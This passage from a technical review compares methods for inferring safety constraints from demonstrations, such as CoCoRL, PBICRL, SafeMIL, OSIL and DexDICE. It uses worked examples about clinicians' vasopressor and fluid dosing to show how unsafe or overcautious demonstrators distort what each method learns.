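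Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, report a method that is robust to both noise and suboptimal demonstrations. It looks for straight boundaries, using the same optimality conditions as Counterfactual KKT. For one boundary with parameters $c$, it solves

$$\min_{c,\;\lambda\ge0}\ \ell(c,\lambda)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c^{\top}x_t\le0\ \text{ for every demonstrated state } x_t ,$$

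where $\ell$ measures how badly the demonstrations fail the optimality conditions (plus a small term that keeps the solution unique), and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the boundary holds the demonstrator back at each step. The method adds boundaries one at a time until another would barely reduce $\ell$.

Suboptimal behaviour only increases $\ell$, but every recorded state has to lie on the safe side of the boundary. In one of the tests, a robot arm had to stay at $x\ge0.9$. A single recorded position at 0.8 would force any boundary parallel to the true one to $x\le0.8$, even if a thousand other demonstrations stopped at 0.9. More data from careless demonstrators would make this worse, because the boundary has to move far enough to include the most extreme violation.

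The robustness tests were also mild. In one, Papadimitriou and Li added small random noise to the recorded positions. In the other, they planned optimal paths for the arm within the true limits. The simulated arm could not follow these paths exactly, so a controller kept steering it back towards them. The arm's actual paths were suboptimal, but they stayed close to the safe, optimal ones.

### Near-optimal clinicians and low blood pressure

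*Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (Benac, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) uses real clinical records and relaxes the assumption that clinicians act optimally. Its method, Inverse Transition Learning, takes the reward as given and infers how patients respond to treatment. The method draws a similar conclusion from what clinicians avoid, though it does not infer constraints.

The method divides the actions in each state into those the clinicians use and those they don't. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the expected future reward after action $a$ in state $s$. For any two used actions $a$ and $b$ and any unused action $a'$, the inferred patient responses must satisfy

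$$|Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)|\le\epsilon,\qquad Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')\ge\epsilon .$$

In words, the treatments clinicians use are about equally good, and the ones they avoid are clearly worse. This suits medicine better than $\beta$ does in one respect, because clinicians often choose among several reasonable drugs without ranking them.

Benac and colleagues applied the method to 1,684 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-IV of patients with low blood pressure. They sorted the patients' conditions into 36 states and allowed four actions: a vasopressor, a dose of fluid, both, or neither. An action counted as used in a state if clinicians chose it in at least 5% of visits to that state.

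That cut-off removes rare mistakes, which is an improvement on methods that accept every recorded decision, but it would not remove common ones. If we apply the 5% cut-off to the hazards that Festor and colleagues counted, it discards the high vasopressor doses given at high blood pressure (2.5%) but keeps the untreated low pressure (54%) and the large volumes of fluid given to patients who already had too much (37%).

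The cut-off also forces the method to model rarely used treatments as worse ones. If clinicians give a vasopressor in only 4% of visits to some state, the method must find patient responses under which the drug is at least $\epsilon$ worse than the usual treatment. Even if the low rate reflects only a shared habit, the model represents it as a difference in how patients respond to the drug.

The reported results cannot show this. In every state, the learned policy preferred an action clinicians commonly used, compared with 52% of states under a standard model of patient responses, but the method imposes that agreement on every state in the records. The researchers also chose $\epsilon$ partly by how well the policy agreed with clinicians in held-out data. In their artificial environments, where the true responses were known, the method generally did better than the alternatives, but the simulated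 experts always chose near-optimal actions.

### Random errors and shared habits

All these models work best when errors differ from one decision to the next. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) explicitly assumes that the noise in its demonstrations averages zero and is independent between time steps, and neither is true of a habit.

Suppose a method estimates a dose limit by averaging where $n$ clinicians stop, spread evenly over $H$ hospitals. Individual clinicians vary around their hospital's custom with standard deviation $\sigma$, hospitals vary around the profession's custom with standard deviation $\tau$, and the profession as a whole is off by $b$. The expected squared error is

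$$b^2+\frac{\tau^2}{H}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

With $b=0.05$, $\tau=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.2$ micrograms, the typical error is 0.15 for four clinicians at one hospital. It is still 0.11 for 400 clinicians at the same hospital, but falls to 0.05 if the 400 are spread over 100 hospitals. More data would not reduce it further, because all clinicians share the remaining error. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV both come from one hospital in Boston, so adding more of its patients mostly reduces the term that is already small.

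Random violations also affect a learned feasibility, but their effect is spread across all patients. In the three-dose example, when clinicians gave a dangerous high dose to a random 20% of patients, the learned cost of that dose was 0.87 for everyone. Suppose they instead gave it to every patient in one recognisable fifth and to nobody else. The total number of errors would be the same, but a method that can identify these patients would learn a cost of 0 for them and 1 for the rest, exactly as if a rule allowed this group the high dose.

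The benchmark's random actions test only scattered unsafe behaviour. A test in which every demonstrator violates the safety constraint in the same situation, such as whenever the robot is about to fall, would be more informative about medicine.

Some robotics research does study limitations that all demonstrators share. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025), competent people all have to move a robot slowly and in segments because of their control interface. The robot learns from them and then explores to find more efficient movements. This works because the researchers know that the interface causes the slowness and because the robot can safely try alternatives. When a system learns from clinicians, researchers usually don't know what causes a shared limitation, and the system usually can't safely try alternatives.

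### From robots to patients

A method that fails when a simulated robot makes random errors is unlikely to work on hospital records, where clinicians share some of the same errors and the method can't test its policy by running it. Even a method that passes the robot test could fail in a hospital, and the benchmark's violation rates don't predict how many patients a policy would harm.

One reason is that the robots' limits are much simpler. The half-cheetah must stay on one side of a line that is in the same place in every run, whereas a safe vasopressor dose depends on the patient and on what has already happened. The researchers also picked limits that made the tests workable. In the driving test, they required a gap of 20 metres between cars, although the two-second rule would mean about 60 at those speeds. They chose the smaller gap because even drivers trained with the true constraint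 kept leaving the road when the gap was larger.

With robots, researchers can also collect new demonstrations where evidence is missing. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) reduces uncertainty about a constraint by choosing new starting points and asking for demonstrations from there. Hospitals cannot collect evidence this way, because they cannot put a patient into shock to see what limits the doctor would keep to.

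Finally, a learned constraint depends on the system it was learned from. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint inference recovers all the states from which failure is unavoidable, not only the failure states themselves. That set depends on how the system moves. A fast robot has to brake well before a wall, so the limit learned from it would be too strict for a slow one. Similarly, a fluid limit learned from patients with healthy hearts could be too loose for patients with heart failure, even if every clinician in the records had treated patients safely.

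## CoCoRL: demonstrators who are safe but not optimal

Most of the methods so far treat reward that a demonstrator passed up as a sign of danger, so an overcautious clinician makes harmless doses look forbidden. Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL) avoids this by ignoring the passed-up reward. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) assume only that every demonstrator is safe. The demonstrators may have different goals and pursue them badly, and the researchers don't need to know those goals.

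The paper's main example is a road junction. Some drivers turn left and others turn right, but all of them follow the same rules about speed and distance. The aim is to learn enough about those rules to let a new car drive straight on.

### Feature expectations and the convex hull

A feature is a number between 0 and 1 that describes one aspect of a state and action, for example 1 if the car is speeding and 0 if it isn't. Write $\mathbf f(s,a)$ for the list of all the features. A policy's feature expectations are its average discounted totals:

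$$\mathbf f(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbf f(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

With one decision per patient and one feature that marks a high dose, this is the share of patients who get a high dose.

CoCoRL assumes that the cost is linear in the features, $c(s,a)=\phi^\top\mathbf f(s,a)$, with unknown weights $\phi$. A policy's expected total cost is then $J(\pi)=\phi^\top\mathbf f(\pi)$. Suppose demonstrators $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$ all keep this cost at or below the bound $\kappa$, and some policy $\pi$ has feature expectations that are a weighted average of theirs, with weights $\lambda_i\ge0$ that sum to 1. Then

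$$J(\pi)=\phi^\top\sum_i\lambda_i\,\mathbf f(\pi_i)=\sum_i\lambda_i J(\pi_i)\;\le\;\sum_i\lambda_i\kappa=\kappa ,$$

so $\pi$ is safe too. If there are several costs, the same argument works for each of them.

The set of all such weighted averages is the convex hull of the demonstrators. With two features, each demonstrator is a point on a plot, and the hull is everything inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Its sides are straight, so each one gives a linear inequality. Standard algorithms can then optimize any new reward subject to these inequalities. The weights $\phi$ appear in the proof, but nobody has to estimate them, and the demonstrators' rewards don't appear at all.

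The simplest way to build a mixture is to pick one demonstrator at random for each patient and follow that demonstrator for the whole stay. Picking again at every decision would lose the guarantee. If one clinician relies on fluid and another on vasopressors, a patient switched halfway might get the full amount of both.

The guarantee also depends heavily on the choice of features. Any policy whose feature averages fall inside the hull counts as safe, so if the only feature is the share of high doses, giving them to the wrong 20% of patients counts the same as giving them to the right 20%. Lindner and colleagues note that with finitely many states and actions, making every state-action pair its own feature ensures that the cost is linear. But adding features increases the number of demonstrators needed to fill out the hull.

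### The three doses again

In the three-dose example, suppose one clinician in five always gives the high dose and the others always give the medium one. High doses then make up 20% of cases, and fitting the usual likelihood (with $\beta=1$) gives them a cost of 0.87. CoCoRL's hull contains every share of high doses from 0 to 100%, so a reward-maximising policy gives everyone the high dose. If that dose is safe, this is the best treatment, despite the other clinicians' caution, but if it is dangerous, CoCoRL does much worse than the usual method.

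Now suppose each of the five clinicians gives the high dose to 20% of their patients. The total is the same, but the hull shrinks to the single value of 20%. The policies CoCoRL allows therefore depend on how much the clinicians differ.

### A cost limit of 0.30

Suppose the true safety limit is that at most 30% of patients get a harmful dose. Three clinicians give harmful doses to 10%, 20% and 25% of their patients. Any mixture of their policies would harm between 10% and 25% of patients, so CoCoRL is safe but slightly too strict.

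Add a fourth clinician with a cost of 0.60. If this clinician has a weight of $w$ in a mixture with the first, the cost is

$$0.10\,(1-w)+0.60\,w=0.10+0.50\,w ,$$

which exceeds 0.30 once $w$ is above 40%. In a mixture with the clinician at 0.25, a weight of just over 14% is enough. If harmful doses also earn reward, the learner will put all the weight on the fourth clinician and end up at twice the limit. Another thousand clinicians at 0.10 would not help, because the hull depends only on the most extreme demonstrators. In the likelihood-based methods with graded feasibility, those thousand would at least have raised the cost of the harmful dose.

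The hull also has a lower limit. A policy that never gives a harmful dose has a cost of 0, which is outside the range from 0.10 to 0.25, so CoCoRL rules it out. This could be serious in sepsis, where Festor and colleagues found that clinicians left very low arterial pressure untreated 54% of the time. If individual clinicians ranged from 45% to 60%, a hull that included this rate as a feature would require the policy to leave at least 45% of such cases untreated. Researchers could delete the lower limit, but only if they already knew which direction was harmful.

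Small samples can also push the edge of the hull too far out. A clinician whose true cost is 0.25 has a 16% chance of showing more than 0.30 in a sample of 50 patients. With 20 such clinicians, there is a 97% chance that at least one does, and the highest estimate sets the edge of the hull. Lindner and colleagues describe a stricter alternative, the guaranteed hull. It puts a margin of error around each demonstrator and keeps only the points that would be in the hull for any true values within those margins. If the margins are wide, the guaranteed hull can be empty.

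### Tests on grids and at a junction

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on 10-by-10 grids with 20 goal cells and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times. They ran 100 random versions of three tests. The first used the same kinds of goals as the demonstrations, and the second used new goals. In the third, 20% of the agent's moves were random during the demonstrations, but its moves always succeeded during the test.

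CoCoRL's policies stayed within the limits in all three tests and approached the best safe reward as the number of demonstrations grew. The comparison methods based on inverse reinforcement learning express the limits as penalties in a reward. These methods broke the limits in every test, including the version that received the demonstrators' true rewards.

A small example from the same paper shows why penalties can fail. An agent has two actions and may take each at most half the time, so the only safe policy is to toss a coin. A reward that makes coin-tossing optimal must be the same for both actions, but then always taking the first action is also optimal, and that breaks the limit.

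An idealised imitator, which picked whichever demonstrator's policy scored best on the new reward, did exactly as well as CoCoRL in the first two tests. A linear reward always reaches its maximum at a corner of the hull, and every corner is a demonstrator, so CoCoRL can match the best demonstrator but never beat it if the environment is unchanged. The imitator became unsafe in the third test because the same actions now led to different cells. CoCoRL limits how often the agent visits the cells, so its learner could work out new actions that respected the limits.

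The driving test used a simulated four-way junction. The limits were 20% of the time for speeding and for driving too close to another car, 10% for leaving the road, and 5% for collisions. With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL's policies earned high rewards. They also stayed safe when the demonstrations showed left and right turns but the new car had to go straight, and when the other drivers became more aggressive. When the hull was small, the search sometimes found no policy inside it, and the car stopped before the junction and earned no reward. Every policy the search found inside the hull respected the true limits. The penalty-based cars mostly avoided crashes but broke the speed and distance limits.

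These results depend on the four features that the researchers chose beforehand to build the hull: speeding, driving too close, colliding and leaving the road. CoCoRL therefore had to learn how much of each was acceptable, but not which kinds of behaviour might be harmful. Leaving out the direction of travel also made it possible to switch to driving straight on. If "went straight" had been a feature, every demonstrator would have scored 0 on it, and the hull would have ruled out going straight. A hospital would similarly have to decide in advance which aspects of treatment could do harm.

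The demonstrators in the driving test were also programs that the researchers had optimised for various rewards within the true limits. The safety proof covers bad drivers who stay within those limits, but the test did not include any.

### Treatments nobody used

Suppose patients do best when a vasopressor starts within the first hour, but every clinician in the records starts it after three to six hours. If the starting time is a feature, the early start is outside the hull, and more records of the same practice will not change that.

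Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set would be guaranteed safe. For any policy outside the hull, there are costs under which all the demonstrators are safe and that policy isn't. Starting the drug in the first hour might be better or might be harmful, and we can't tell which from the safety assumption alone.

If the demonstrators were assumed to be optimal, any policy that did better than a demonstrator at that demonstrator's own goal would have to be unsafe. The safety of other policies outside the hull would remain uncertain. CoCoRL does not assume optimality and excludes every policy outside the hull.

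CoCoRL is guaranteed to eventually find the best safe policy only if the demonstrators are at least approximately optimal. For perfectly optimal demonstrators with linear rewards, the paper gives a formula for how many are enough to keep the chance of missing that policy at or below 5%. That number is about 1,060 if the true safe set has 10 corners and about 15,200 if it has 100. These are worst-case figures, and the driving test needed far fewer.

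### Several tasks and a given class of constraints

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) criticises CoCoRL for making the learner replay what the demonstrators did, which could be far from optimal on a new task. The criticism is fair for the grid tests but less so for the junction, where the hull left the direction free.

Their own method goes back to using known rewards. It also assumes that the true constraint belongs to a class that the researchers choose in advance, such as all straight boundaries. It then alternates between two steps:

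1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint.
2. Pick the constraint in the class that the policies so far break most, compared with the demonstrator.

Kim and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, one of these constraints leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and violates the true constraint by hardly any more. The demonstrator doesn't have to be optimal, which the researchers say they hadn't noticed until an anonymous reviewer pointed it out. However, the guarantee is relative to the demonstrator, so if the demonstrator is the clinician with a cost of 0.60, the policy may also have a cost of 0.60.

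With only one task, the method can still forbid too much. Kim and colleagues tested this with a four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. A constraint learned from one task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Averaging ten separately learned constraints also failed. A single constraint learned from all ten tasks together roughly reproduced the maze, since a corridor that is useless for one task may be the obvious route for another. The earlier *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) also learns a constraint shared across tasks, and allows demonstrators to be suboptimal by a bounded amount.

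In a simpler test, the method recovered the true limits, largely because the constraint had to be a linear function of the robot's speed or position. Kim and colleagues then added random noise to the demonstrator's actions. The learned constraint was no longer exact, but the policy earned more reward than the noisy demonstrator and was just as safe. Like the benchmark with contaminated demonstrations, this experiment tests how the method handles scattered errors, not habits that demonstrators share.

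A class of constraints can also allow a treatment that no clinician tried. If the class contains only caps on the dose, it does not restrict timing, so a policy may start a vasopressor in the first hour even if no clinician did. The policy may do this because of the class the researchers chose, without support from any patient's record.

Without a narrow class, the proof requires as many different optimal demonstrators as there are state-action pairs to identify the constraint exactly. With the 750 states of the AI Clinician and, say, 25 combinations of doses, that would mean 18,750 demonstrators. Kim and colleagues consider this unrealistic and settle for a guarantee that holds on average over new tasks of the same kind. Yang and Sibai (2025) build on the method in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* and warn that it can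 still mark safe states as forbidden if the demonstrators never visit them.

Two further assumptions make the method hard to use in a hospital. The version for several tasks considers only constraints that every demonstrator satisfies, so one unsafe demonstrator excludes the true constraint. The tasks must also share the same limits and dynamics. Doctors have different goals for septic shock and for a brain haemorrhage, but the patients' bodies also respond differently to treatment.

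### SafeQIL and excessive caution

Some of the excess caution in constraint inference comes from judging whole trajectories. A trajectory's feasibility is the product of its steps' feasibilities, so a hundred steps at 0.99 each give only 0.37, and a single step at 0.01 makes the whole trajectory look forbidden. Papadopoulos and Vouros argue that this gives an agent no credit for returning to safety after one doubtful step.

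Their method, SafeQIL, assigns a value to each step instead. The less a state resembles the demonstrated ones, the more a penalty replaces the task's reward. The penalty is the logarithm of the estimated probability that the state belongs among the demonstrated ones, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of −0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives −4.6. SafeQIL also pushes the value of actions in unfamiliar states below an estimate taken from the demonstrations. An unfamiliar step can still be worth taking if it leads back to familiar states, whereas CoCoRL would exclude any policy whose averages fall outside the hull.

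Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four simulated robot tasks, each with 40 demonstrations in which people used a keyboard and broke no limits. The table gives average reward, then average cost. VICRL is one of the methods from the robot benchmark, and the last column shows a standard algorithm with no constraint.

| Task | People | SafeQIL | VICRL | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 11.4 / 0 | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 27.5 / 49 |
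| Circle within a boundary | 24.3 / 0 | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 58.8 / 392 |
| Press buttons | 14.1 / 0 | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 19.5 / 299 |
| Push an object | 7.5 / 0 | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 1.5 / 245 |

SafeQIL's reward fell less than VICRL's on the last two tasks, which is some evidence that caution hinders it less. But its reward was still negative on both, and on all four tasks it broke limits that the people had kept. Its results on the button-pressing task varied widely between the three training runs. SafeQIL also learns partly by trial and error, so nobody could train it directly on patients.

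### Grouping the demonstrators

CoCoRL and Kim and colleagues' method both assume that all demonstrators share one set of constraints. In *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues instead assume several types of expert, each with its own constraints, and trajectories that are not labelled by type. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the method estimates how likely each type is to produce each state and action, and assigns every trajectory to the type that most probably produced it. It then alternates between inferring a constraint for each type and training a policy for each.

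This seems well suited to legitimate disagreement, such as one hospital restricting fluids and another giving them freely. Each hospital would get its own constraint instead of an average that describes neither one's practice.

A group of consistently unsafe clinicians would also get its own constraint. In the three-dose example, one in five clinicians always gives the high dose. If that dose is dangerous, pooling the records would at least give it a high cost. If the method separates the clinicians correctly, the high dose has a cost of 1 in the cautious group and 0 in the other. A policy trained for the second group would give every patient the dangerous dose without breaking its learned constraint. The second group's poor treatment would look optimal, which Gaurav and colleagues suspect could also happen with their own method.

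The separation could still help a human reviewer by grouping the high-dose clinicians' records together, so that the reviewer could compare their patients' outcomes with those of equally sick patients in other groups. But the method groups trajectories by the patients' states as well as by treatment, so it might put the sickest patients in one group regardless of who treated them. The looser constraint would then reflect the patients' greater need rather than worse practice.

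One could also require a policy to satisfy every group's constraint. In the example, this would correctly rule out the high dose if it is dangerous. But if the dose is safe and the other four clinicians are merely cautious, ruling it out would repeat the error that CoCoRL avoids.

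## Ranked demonstrations and labelled bad examples

The records alone are not enough to identify unsafe clinicians, so that information has to come from elsewhere. One option is to ask people to rank some of the trajectories or pick out a few that were clearly bad. The demonstrations can then include unsafe ones, as long as these people can recognise them.

### Ranking groups of trajectories

Papadimitriou and Brown call their method preference-based Bayesian inverse constraint reinforcement learning (PBICRL). A reviewer sorts trajectories into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and the method looks for penalties that would explain the sorting. It takes the ordinary reward as given and adds an unknown penalty for each feature of a state:

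$$r(s)=r_{\text{known}}(s)+\sum_k c_k\,w_k\,\phi_k(s).$$

Here $\phi_k(s)$ is the value of feature $k$ (for instance, 1 if the dose is high), $w_k$ is the penalty, written as a negative number, and $c_k$ is 1 if the feature is a constraint and 0 if it isn't.

Write $\bar r(\tau)$ for the average reward per step of a trajectory, penalties included. If the reviewer put $\tau_i$ in a better group than $\tau_j$, the model gives that judgement the probability

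$$P(\tau_i\succ\tau_j)=\frac{e^{\beta\bar r(\tau_i)-m}}{e^{\beta\bar r(\tau_i)-m}+e^{\beta\bar r(\tau_j)}} .$$

With $m=0$ this is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn scores into the probability that one option beats another. The parameter $\beta$ now describes how consistently the reviewer follows the reward, not how well the clinician did. The margin $m$ counts against the better trajectory, so the penalties must separate the two groups by more for the ranking to be likely under the model. Each pair of groups has its own margin. The likelihood of the whole ranking is the product of these probabilities over every pair of trajectories from different groups.

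PBICRL then searches for the best penalties by trial and error:

1. Pick a feature at random, and either flip its switch or change its penalty slightly.
2. Recompute the likelihood of the ranking.
3. Keep the change if the likelihood rises. If it falls, keep the change with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old one.
4. After many rounds, return the most likely penalties and switches.

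The search never trains a policy, whereas the usual ICRL loop trains one in every round. It assumes that the reviewers' judgements follow the known reward plus penalties on the chosen features, but not that any demonstrator was safe or optimal.

### One comparison with numbers

Suppose a reviewer compares two stays of ten steps each. The clinician in stay A never gave a high dose, and the average written reward was 0.6. In stay B the clinician gave a high dose at four of the ten steps, and the average written reward was 0.8. The reviewer ranks A above B. Write $p$ for the size of the penalty on a high dose. B's average reward is then $0.8-0.4p$, and with $\beta=1$ the model gives

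$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.4p-0.2-m)}} .$$

| Penalty $p$ | Probability with $m=0$ | Probability with $m=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 10% |
| 3 | 73% | 27% |
| 8 | 95% | 73% |
| 13 | 99% | 95% |

Without a penalty, the model predicts that the reviewer will prefer B, so the ranking is evidence for a penalty. A margin of 2 raises the penalty needed for any given probability by 5.

The probability keeps rising as the penalty grows, so a ranking without contradictions shows that high doses are bad but not how bad. The margin is meant to set the scale, but somebody has to choose it.

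The reviewer also doesn't give a reason. If the reviewer preferred A because its antibiotics started earlier, and the features don't include their timing, the method will treat the high dose as the fault.

### Tests of PBICRL on simulated robots

In one test by Papadimitriou and Brown, a point moved across a plane towards a goal, with a penalty of 10 for entering an orange region and 100 for entering a red one. They used three groups of 60 trajectories. Sorting the trajectories into these groups yields 10,800 comparisons, which saves the reviewer a lot of work. However, putting a single trajectory in the worst group instead of the best makes about 120 of those comparisons wrong.

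With all margins at zero, PBICRL correctly identified the two forbidden regions, whereas an earlier method without the on-off switches also put weight on features that were not constraints. But PBICRL did not capture how much worse the red region was until the researchers tuned the margins. They specified that the gap between the bad and very bad groups was about four times the gap between good and bad, tried various margins, and kept those that reproduced this ratio.

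The ratio came from the simulator's true rewards. A doctor reviewing charts would have to judge that one difference in care was four times as serious as another, which seems much harder than ranking the charts.

Two further tests compared PBICRL with the soft-constraint method of Gaurav and colleagues. In one test, a running robot received a penalty for going beyond position 8, and in the other, a four-legged robot received one for going beyond position 10. PBICRL had to find these positions from 100 good and 100 bad trajectories.

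| Robot | True limit | Typical error, PBICRL | Typical error, Gaurav and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 8 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| Four-legged robot | 10 | 0.4 | 10.2 |

These errors are square roots of the reported mean squared errors. The older method put the limit near the robots' starting position, but some of the 200 demonstrations it received as good broke the limit, so the comparison mostly shows the value of correct labels. PBICRL was also six to seven times faster.

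### SafeMIL: a few bad examples and many unlabelled ones

Ranking every trajectory is impractical for a hospital with tens of thousands of stays. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) requires people to label only a small set of bad trajectories. The rest can be a mixture of good and bad. The method uses no rewards or costs and works entirely from stored data.

Its name refers to multiple-instance learning, in which labels apply to "bags" of items and not to the items themselves. A bag here is a group of trajectories:

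1. Draw one bag of trajectories from the labelled bad set and one from the unlabelled set.
2. Use a neural network to give every state-action pair a cost between 0 and 1, and add up the costs over each trajectory.
3. Train the network so that the bad bag has a higher average total than the unlabelled one, using the Bradley–Terry model again.
4. Train a policy to imitate the unlabelled trajectories, giving exponentially less weight to those with a higher learned cost.

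To save computation, the bags hold short pieces of trajectories, five or ten steps long. Many pieces of a bad trajectory are harmless, but the average cost over 128 pieces should still be higher for the bad bag.

Burnwal and colleagues argue that large bags make the comparison reliable. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabelled trajectories is safe, a bag of $K$ contains at least one safe trajectory with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^K$, which is 99.9% for $\alpha=5\%$ and $K=128$. They conclude that the bad bag has the higher cost with the same probability, but this requires all bad trajectories to have similar costs. If the costs of individual trajectories instead have a standard deviation of half the gap between good and bad, the bad bag has the higher cost only about 78% of the time, because a few safe trajectories barely change the average of 128.

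What the network learns is easiest to see with very large bags. Let $h(s,a)$ be how often a state-action pair occurs in an average bad trajectory, $u(s,a)$ how often it occurs in an average unlabelled one, and $\hat c(s,a)$ its learned cost. The difference between the two bags' scores is

$$\sum_{s,a}\hat c(s,a)\,\big[h(s,a)-u(s,a)\big].$$

Training maximises this difference, so it pushes the cost towards 1 for pairs that are more common in the bad set and towards 0 for pairs that are less common there, whether or not those pairs caused the harm.

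The experiments used 50 bad and 200 unlabelled trajectories for each of six simulated robot tasks. The table shows each policy's cost minus that of a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs, so lower is better.

| Task | SafeMIL | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, speed limit | 1.2 | 6.9 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 10.2 | 60.4 |
| Four-legged robot, speed limit | 0.9 | 25.7 |
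| Reach goals | 5.6 | 10.3 |
| Circle within a boundary | 39.2 | 4.8 |
| Press buttons | −10.3 | −15.4 |

SafeMIL was safest on four tasks and clearly less safe than the best alternative on the circling task. Its reward was close to or above the reference policy's on every task except the swimmer, where it was 87% as high. Burnwal and colleagues report a median safety improvement of 3.7 times over the best alternative. That figure overstates the difference, because subtracting the reference policy's cost inflates the ratios. If the reference policy for the four-legged robot had a cost of 10, for example, the total costs would be 10.9 and 35.7, a ratio of about 3 instead of 30.

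The unlabelled set was also unusually clear-cut, because the researchers took its safe trajectories from the quarter with the lowest costs and its unsafe ones from the quarter with the highest.

### OSIL: learning from intermediate cases

*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) describes a second method by the same researchers, which drops that restriction. The method's large unlabelled set contains every trajectory that earned at least half the maximum reward, whatever its cost. The 50 bad examples come from the 30% with the highest costs.

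OSIL learns its cost with two losses. The ranking loss gives a bad trajectory a higher total cost than an unlabelled one. The contrastive loss makes the network's internal descriptions of steps more similar when the steps come from the same short stretch, and less similar when they don't. Neighbouring steps then tend to get similar costs, which helps when the labels do not identify the step that went wrong.

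The policy training also differs. SafeMIL chooses which trajectories to copy, but OSIL also estimates the future cost of each action and can steer away from what the demonstrators did. It minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\hat c}(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big],$$

where the first average runs over the unlabelled records and rewards imitation, and $Q_{\hat c}$ is the expected total cost from the first state onwards. The weight $\alpha$ (not SafeMIL's fraction of safe trajectories) grows when the policy's actions look costlier than the recorded ones.

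Because OSIL has no access to rewards, it relies on imitation to keep the policy effective. Burnwal and colleagues prove that a policy close to the demonstrators' cannot get much less reward than they did. This helps only if the demonstrators got high reward, an assumption the researchers call a key limitation. OSIL therefore drops the assumption that the demonstrators are safe but keeps a weaker form of the assumption that they are optimal.

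Averaged over the same six tasks, OSIL was about 2.8 times better on safety than the best comparison method. The comparison did not include SafeMIL. OSIL's learned cost matched the true total cost of trajectories well on three tasks and partially on the other three. On the circling task, safety declined gradually as the number of bad examples fell from 50 to 5.

Another experiment is more relevant to medicine. Until then, all the bad examples had earned high reward, like those of an effective but unsafe clinician. On two tasks, the researchers instead used bad examples with high cost and low reward, and added more low-reward trajectories to the unlabelled set. Neither OSIL nor any comparison method learned a safe policy. There are many ways to earn low reward, so 50 examples cover them poorly, and few show the dangerous behaviour that the policy must avoid.

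Hospital cases that reviewers flag would probably look more like this second set, because an overdose that damages the organs also tends to worsen the measurements the reward is based on.

### DexDICE: a safe group and an effective group

*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) requires two sets of expert demonstrations: one that is safe but may be inefficient, and one that earns high reward but may break the limits. It therefore still makes the safety assumption, but only about the first set. It also uses a large unlabelled set to help it learn how actions lead from one state to the next.

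Write $d_\pi$ for how often each state-action pair occurs under the policy, and $d_S$ and $d_P$ for how often it occurs in the safe and high-performing demonstrations. DexDICE solves

$$\min_\pi\; D_{\text{KL}}(d_\pi\,\|\,d_P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname{supp}(d_\pi)\subseteq\operatorname{supp}(d_S).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are, and supp is the set of pairs that occur at all. So the policy should imitate the high performers as closely as it can, using only actions that the safe demonstrators took in the same state.

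A classifier learns to tell the safe demonstrations from the unlabelled ones. The method rejects state-action pairs whose safety score is below a cut-off, which Seo and colleagues set to reject less than 1% of the safe demonstrations. It then weights each recorded decision and trains a policy by weighted imitation.

The constraint does not limit how often the policy takes an accepted action. This avoids one kind of overcaution, because the policy may use a good treatment often even if careful clinicians rarely use it. But it also makes mistakes in the safe set more dangerous. If supposedly safe clinicians wrongly gave a high dose in 2% of their decisions, a cut-off that rejects less than 1% of their decisions could not remove all of those doses, and the policy could then give the high dose to every similar patient. A treatment that no safe clinician used stays forbidden, as in CoCoRL.

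DexDICE stayed within the cost limit on 31 of 38 simulated robot and driving tasks, with ten demonstrations in each expert set. A comparison method that also copied how often the safe group took each action stayed within the limit on 32, but usually earned less reward. DexDICE earned the most reward of the methods that stayed within the limit on 19 tasks, and the comparison method did so on nine.

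Seo and colleagues also tested DexDICE on a real wheeled robot. One person drove the robot 114 times by joystick, including ten deliberately fast runs and ten deliberately cautious ones. With DexDICE, the robot reached the goal in all ten test runs without coming too close to an obstacle, in 16.9 seconds on average. A robot trained to imitate only the cautious runs took 36 seconds and succeeded eight times out of ten. Ten runs is a small sample, though, and a robot that failed a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding in all ten.

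The paper also proves that an ideal version of the policy never enters the unsafe region if every demonstrated safe action really is safe. The proof doesn't cover the policy that runs on the robot, because that policy gives every action at least a small probability.

### Who would judge patient records

Seo and colleagues mention healthcare as a field where some demonstrations favour efficiency and others favour safety. But the published tests of PBICRL, SafeMIL, OSIL and DexDICE all use robots or simulated vehicles, not patient records. In the simulations, the researchers could sort trajectories by their true rewards and costs. A hospital would need people to do the sorting, or a substitute such as sorting clinicians' actions automatically or using death as the label.

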